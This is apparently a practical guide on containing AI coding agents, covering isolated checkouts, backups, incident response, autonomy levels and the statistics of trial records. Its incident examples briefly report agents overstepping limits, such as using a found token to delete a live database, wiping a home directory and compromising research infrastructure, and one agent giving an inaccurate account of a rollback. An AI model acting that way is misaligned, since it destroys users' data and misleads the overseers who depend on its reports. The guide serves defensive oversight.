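Most of the preparation happens before the agent starts.

1. Give the agent a disposable checkout. A Git worktree isn't enough, because it shares its stored history with the main repository. A separate clone avoids this:

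```bash
git clone --no-hardlinks billing billing-agent
cd billing-agent
git remote remove origin
```

The `--no-hardlinks` option copies the history files instead of linking to them. It's safer to run the agent in a container that can access only `billing-agent`, and to check that folder for links that lead elsewhere. It also helps to push the original to a remote server first, using credentials the agent doesn't have.

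2. Take a snapshot of anything outside Git that the task could affect, and store it under a separate account. Keep some older copies for longer than damage is likely to go unnoticed.

3. Supply credentials for a test database only. Search the agent's environment for other tokens, including ones created for harmless purposes, and replace broad tokens with narrow ones.

4. Turn on delayed deletion where the host offers it. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has waited 48 hours before carrying out any volume deletion, during which the customer can cancel it. Send the deletion notice to someone who will read it, since a 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening. The delay doesn't cover commands inside the database. For those, Railway's documentation describes point-in-time recovery, which archives a log of every change and can restore the database to a chosen moment.

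If something does go wrong, the order matters.

1. End the agent's process and revoke its credentials. Typing "stop" leaves it able to act again.

2. Copy the damaged state before anyone tries to fix it. It may contain data that is newer than the last backup.

3. Work out what happened from the trajectory, the database logs and the host's records. The agent's explanation may be wrong, as Replit's was about the rollback.

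4. List everything that left the system, such as packages, messages and exposed passwords. Each needs its own remedy, and a leaked password needs replacing even if every file is back.

5. Restore the data beside the damaged copy, compare the two and then switch over. Railway's restore keeps the previous volume, but it removes any backups newer than the one restored, so export those first if they might matter. Check for accounts or permissions that the agent created.

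6. Before resuming the agent's session, find out which actions it would repeat. One user in Yan's study refused to press "Continue" on an old checkpoint because it might have redone work with real effects.

### A timed rehearsal

A backup doesn't guarantee a working restore. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer tried to restore an empty production database from its daily backups. Each attempt created a volume that never connected to the database and disappeared after about 20 minutes.

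A rehearsal should use a disposable copy of the system that cannot access the original. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who lost his data folder and a week's work during a safety test of a clean-up script.

For the fictional billing program, one person deletes the tables in the copy without warning, and a colleague has to notice and restore them using only the written instructions. The colleague shouldn't need the agent or the account it used. Suppose the rehearsal goes like this:

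| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Nightly backup finishes |
| 15:10 | Tables deleted |
| 15:50 | Colleague notices |
| 17:20 | Data restored and checked |

The outage lasts 2 hours 10 minutes, and 13 hours 10 minutes of new data are missing. Point-in-time recovery to 15:09 would reduce the missing data to about a minute, but the colleague would still take 40 minutes to notice the problem. An alert when a table's row count suddenly falls could eliminate most of that delay.

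At the end of the rehearsal, the colleague should check more than whether the database starts, for example by comparing row counts with the last known figures, opening a few recent invoices and running the export. The team should repeat the rehearsal whenever it changes its host, its backup settings or the agent's credentials.

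## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

Someone has to decide which steps an agent can take without asking, and the decision can differ between folders. For example, an agent might be allowed to merge its own documentation fixes but need a person's approval for every change to the code that calculates invoices.

### Four levels of autonomy

| Level | What the agent does | Violation rate the owner can bear | Worst loss the owner has to be able to bear |
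|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Reads the code and suggests changes, which a person makes | High, because nothing changes until a person acts | A leak of whatever the agent can read |
| 2. Edit | Edits an isolated copy and opens a pull request, which a person merges | Moderate, if reviewers catch most violations | A bad change that a reviewer approved |
| 3. Merge within set paths | Merges changes to permitted folders when the automatic checks pass | Low enough that the checks alone keep losses small | A bad change to those folders that reaches users before anyone reads it |
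| 4. Act on live systems | Deploys releases, runs migrations or changes data | Usually lower than a trial can establish | Anything its credentials allow |

An agent's real level of autonomy depends on what it can reach. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment, but a token it found put it at level 4. An agent that can merge can also change the live system if the project deploys every merge automatically. Level 3 then suits only folders that don't go into the release, unless a person starts each deployment.

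The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all the work but left the one decision that affected the running system to a person.

### When a review pays for itself

The choice between levels 2 and 3 is mostly about whether human review is worth its cost. Let *p* now be the chance that a change contains a violation (earlier, *p* was the chance that it met every constraint). The automatic checks catch a share *d* of violations, and a reviewer catches a share *q* of the rest. *L* is the loss from a violation that gets through, and *h* is the cost of one review. Review pays when

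*p*(1 − *d*)*qL* > *h*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. With *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.7, a reviewer catches a violation in 2.8% of changes (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7). If a miss costs $5,000, review is worth $140 per change, which is more than its cost of $60. If a miss costs $500, review is worth only $14, so the team loses money on it. Review breaks even when a miss costs about $2,140.

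Whether to delegate the work at all is a separate question. Suppose each change by the agent saves $200 of a developer's time. A violation gets through in 4% of changes without review and 1.2% with it.

| Loss from a miss | Value of review | Net gain per change, no review | Net gain per change, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $14 | $180 | $134 |
| $5,000 | $140 | $0 | $80 |
| $50,000 | $1,400 | −$1,800 | −$460 |

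The first row supports level 3 and the second supports level 2. In the third row, neither level is worthwhile, so the owner can keep the agent at level 1 or improve the odds. For example, reviewed changes would break even if *p* fell from 10% to about 2.3%. These figures leave out losses from the developer's own mistakes, which a fairer comparison would subtract.

The result depends heavily on *q*, the reviewer's catch rate for violations that the automatic checks missed. If *q* is really 0.2, reviewing the $5,000 changes is worth only $40, which is less than the review costs.

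### Losses too large to average

The rule assumes that the owner can recover from a bad result, so that gains and losses even out over many changes. That assumption fails when a loss would end the business.

Suppose an agent makes 50 changes a day to a live system, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the database and its backups, which would cost $2 million. The average loss is $20 per change, so by the rule a $60 approval isn't worth it, even if the approver catches everything. But the agent makes 12,500 changes in a year of 250 working days, and the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 12%. A company with $300,000 in the bank would have that chance of closing each year.

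Adding an approver may not help much either, because few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. Reducing the worst loss is more effective. If the agent can't reach the backup and the team has rehearsed restoring from it, the same mistake might cost $20,000 in lost working time, which is small enough for the rule to work.

Before applying the expected-loss rule, the owner should therefore check whether the worst thing the agent's credentials allow would do more damage than the owner can bear. If it would, the agent shouldn't have those credentials, however low the estimated violation rate is. That estimate is usually a guess, because nobody can measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 in a local trial.

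### How many clean tasks a claim needs

If an agent's true violation rate is *r*, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks with no violations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 100 clean tasks, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation.

| To show that the rate is below | Tasks needed with no violations | Tasks needed with one violation |
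|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

A team can establish the first two rows in a few weeks of ordinary work. Most teams can't establish the last row, because 3,000 tasks at 50 a week take more than a year, and the model will probably have changed by then. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports four launches in the Gemini 4 family alone.

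A clean record can overstate how reliably an agent follows a codebase's rules, for three reasons. It provides no evidence about rules that no task triggered. Tasks with undetected violations also count as clean, so if the trial's checks find only half of all violations, 100 clean tasks are compatible with a true violation rate near 6%. Finally, the tasks may not resemble the work the agent will do once it has more freedom, especially if developers have given it only easy jobs.

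### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), if each run is independent. This is the right calculation for eight different tasks picked at random. For eight runs of the same task, such as a weekly dependency update, the chance also depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it has a 90% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a randomly chosen task.

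Research from 2026 suggests that coding agents fall somewhere between succeeding on the same tasks every time and having an equal chance on each task. When Liu and Han reran seven models, the median model's outcome changed on 13% of the hardest tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task, close to Claude Opus 5's success rate, would get a different outcome on about 32% of them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The comparison is rough because the seven models had different success rates, but it suggests that agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. Khatri's two agents look less consistent, since one or the other had mixed results on six of their 15 shared tasks.

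If agents also follow most instructions either always or never, as Voria and colleagues' data suggest, a team can find many of an agent's weaknesses by running each task once, and then correct them one by one.

Repeated runs can't replace a wide range of tasks. If the agent behaves identically every time it repeats a task, ten clean runs on each of ten tasks provide only as much evidence as one clean run on each. The upper bound on the violation rate is then 26%, instead of the 3% that clean runs on 100 different tasks would give.

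Repetition matters more when testing for a known danger. An agent with a 25% chance of repeating a known mistake on each run will still pass three test runs in a row 42% of the time. A 25% rate is within the range Wang and colleagues found for the incidents they rebuilt, and ruling it out at 95% confidence takes 11 runs without the mistake.

### What organizations delegate now

The most detailed figures come from companies that build the models, whose staff are unusually skilled at using agents. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Rundown AI.

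| Company and date in 2026 | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April | New code that AI generated, subject to engineers' approval | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, October | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |
| Anthropic, mid-year | The company's code that Claude wrote | 80% |
| Anthropic, August | AI research and development work that Claude led | 26% |
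| OpenAI, October | Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished without help | 46% |
| OpenAI, October | The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 35% |

The two Google figures are compatible because AI can write every line of a change that a person directed. In the remaining 12% of Google DeepMind's changes, nobody steered or contributed, but someone may have approved the result. At Anthropic, "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

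These companies seem to work mostly at level 2, with agents doing a growing share of the editing. None of the figures shows how much code agents merge without a person involved. The closest public evidence is from the repositories sampled in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, where by February roughly 12% of agents' merges had no review.

Long tasks still need human attention along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. By then, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. Nobody can closely follow that many agents at once, so the owner has to choose which ones to watch.

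### Faster delegation or more caution

Keeping every change at level 2 has a drawback. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to estimate the effects of AI coding tools, based on differences in when the firms adopted them. Agents raised coding productivity, but those gains only partly turned into more software. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

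*Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article on what appears to be the same study, reports a 49% increase in review time. If reviewers' working time rose that much, the $60 review would cost about $89, and review would save money only when the potential loss exceeds about $3,190. The increase in cost may be smaller, because the measured time could include waiting. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic too.

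Agents are also improving quickly, so a limit based on last spring's trial may now be too strict. OpenAI's 46% and 35% were up from 23% and 13% in March. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress.

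But these figures measure how much agents get done, and a project's owner also needs to know how often they break its rules. OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations of agents' research cover narrow tasks with easily verified results. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it.

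An agent's violations can increase even when its violation rate falls, if the team gives it more work. An agent that makes 100 changes a month with a 10% violation rate produces 10 violations. If the rate halves and the team responds by assigning it 300 changes a month, it produces 15. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute raises a similar concern about AI research, where faster progress could outpace the testing of safeguards.

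The case for speed is convincing for work that a team can check automatically and undo with `git revert`. Reviewing all of it leaves less time to review changes that could do real harm. The case is much weaker for level 4, because a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but a deleted database does just as much damage. Chen and Stratton's results are also a reason to keep reviewing consequential code, since the reviewers in their study are asking for more corrections than before.

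### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

1. Start each kind of work at level 2 and record its violations separately, because a good record on one kind is little evidence about another. Documentation, with its high merge rates, is a sensible first candidate for level 3.

2. Choose the pass mark before the trial. For example, the team might require 59 clean documentation changes, or 93 with at most one violation, to show a rate below 5%. A team that simply continues until the numbers look good will approve some agents by luck.

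3. Before granting level 4, rehearse the dangers on a disposable copy of the system. Leave a powerful token in an unrelated file, or point a test configuration at what looks like the live database, and run each scenario at least 11 times. Passing doesn't prove that the agent is safe, but failing is a good reason to stop.

4. Widen one permission at a time, and enforce the new limit outside the model. For level 3, the merge check should reject any change that touches a file outside the permitted folders. For level 4, start with one reversible action, such as restarting a test service, and a credential that allows nothing else.

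5. Keep reviewing some of the merged changes. Sampling alone can be slow. Suppose an agent merges 40 changes a week, 5% contain a violation, and a reviewer who catches 70% of violations reads one change in ten. The reviewer will take about seven weeks on average to find the first one. It is therefore worth reading everything for the first few weeks after widening a permission.

6. Decide in advance what will end the arrangement. One violation that could have cost more than the owner can bear should be enough, even if it did no harm. For smaller ones, the team can use a count. If the tolerable rate is 1%, two or more violations in a batch of 20 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so they justify a return to level 2 while someone looks for the cause.

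7. Withdraw autonomy by removing merge rights and credentials, and check where the work goes next. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. Astra's share of the computing power for the affected work fell sharply, but increased use of other models made up about 85% of the drop. Developers who lose one agent may likewise switch to another that nobody has tested.

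### Retesting after a change

A trial result applies only to the combination of model, harness and repository tested, so the team should record the exact versions and settings with each result and turn off automatic model updates where the provider allows it.

| What changed | What to test again | Autonomy in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its reasoning setting | All constraint checks on a fixed set of recent tasks, and the rehearsed dangers | Level 2, and no live credentials |
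| Harness, including updates | Whether context files load, whether hooks and permission rules block a planted violation, then the constraint checks | Level 2 until the blocks work |
| Repository rules or layout | Path rules and the checkers for the changed rules | Level 2 in the affected folders |
| Deployment, credentials or connected services | What the agent can reach, and the restore | No live access |
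| Automatic checks | A known good change and a known bad one | Human review of everything those checks covered |

A fixed set of about 60 tasks can reveal a collapse in compliance but not a small decline. If the old model violated constraints in three of the 60 tasks and the new one does so in six, the difference could easily be due to chance. In that case, the team can keep reviewing the new model's changes until it has enough results to tell whether compliance has declined. The team should also replace some of the tasks regularly to limit contamination.
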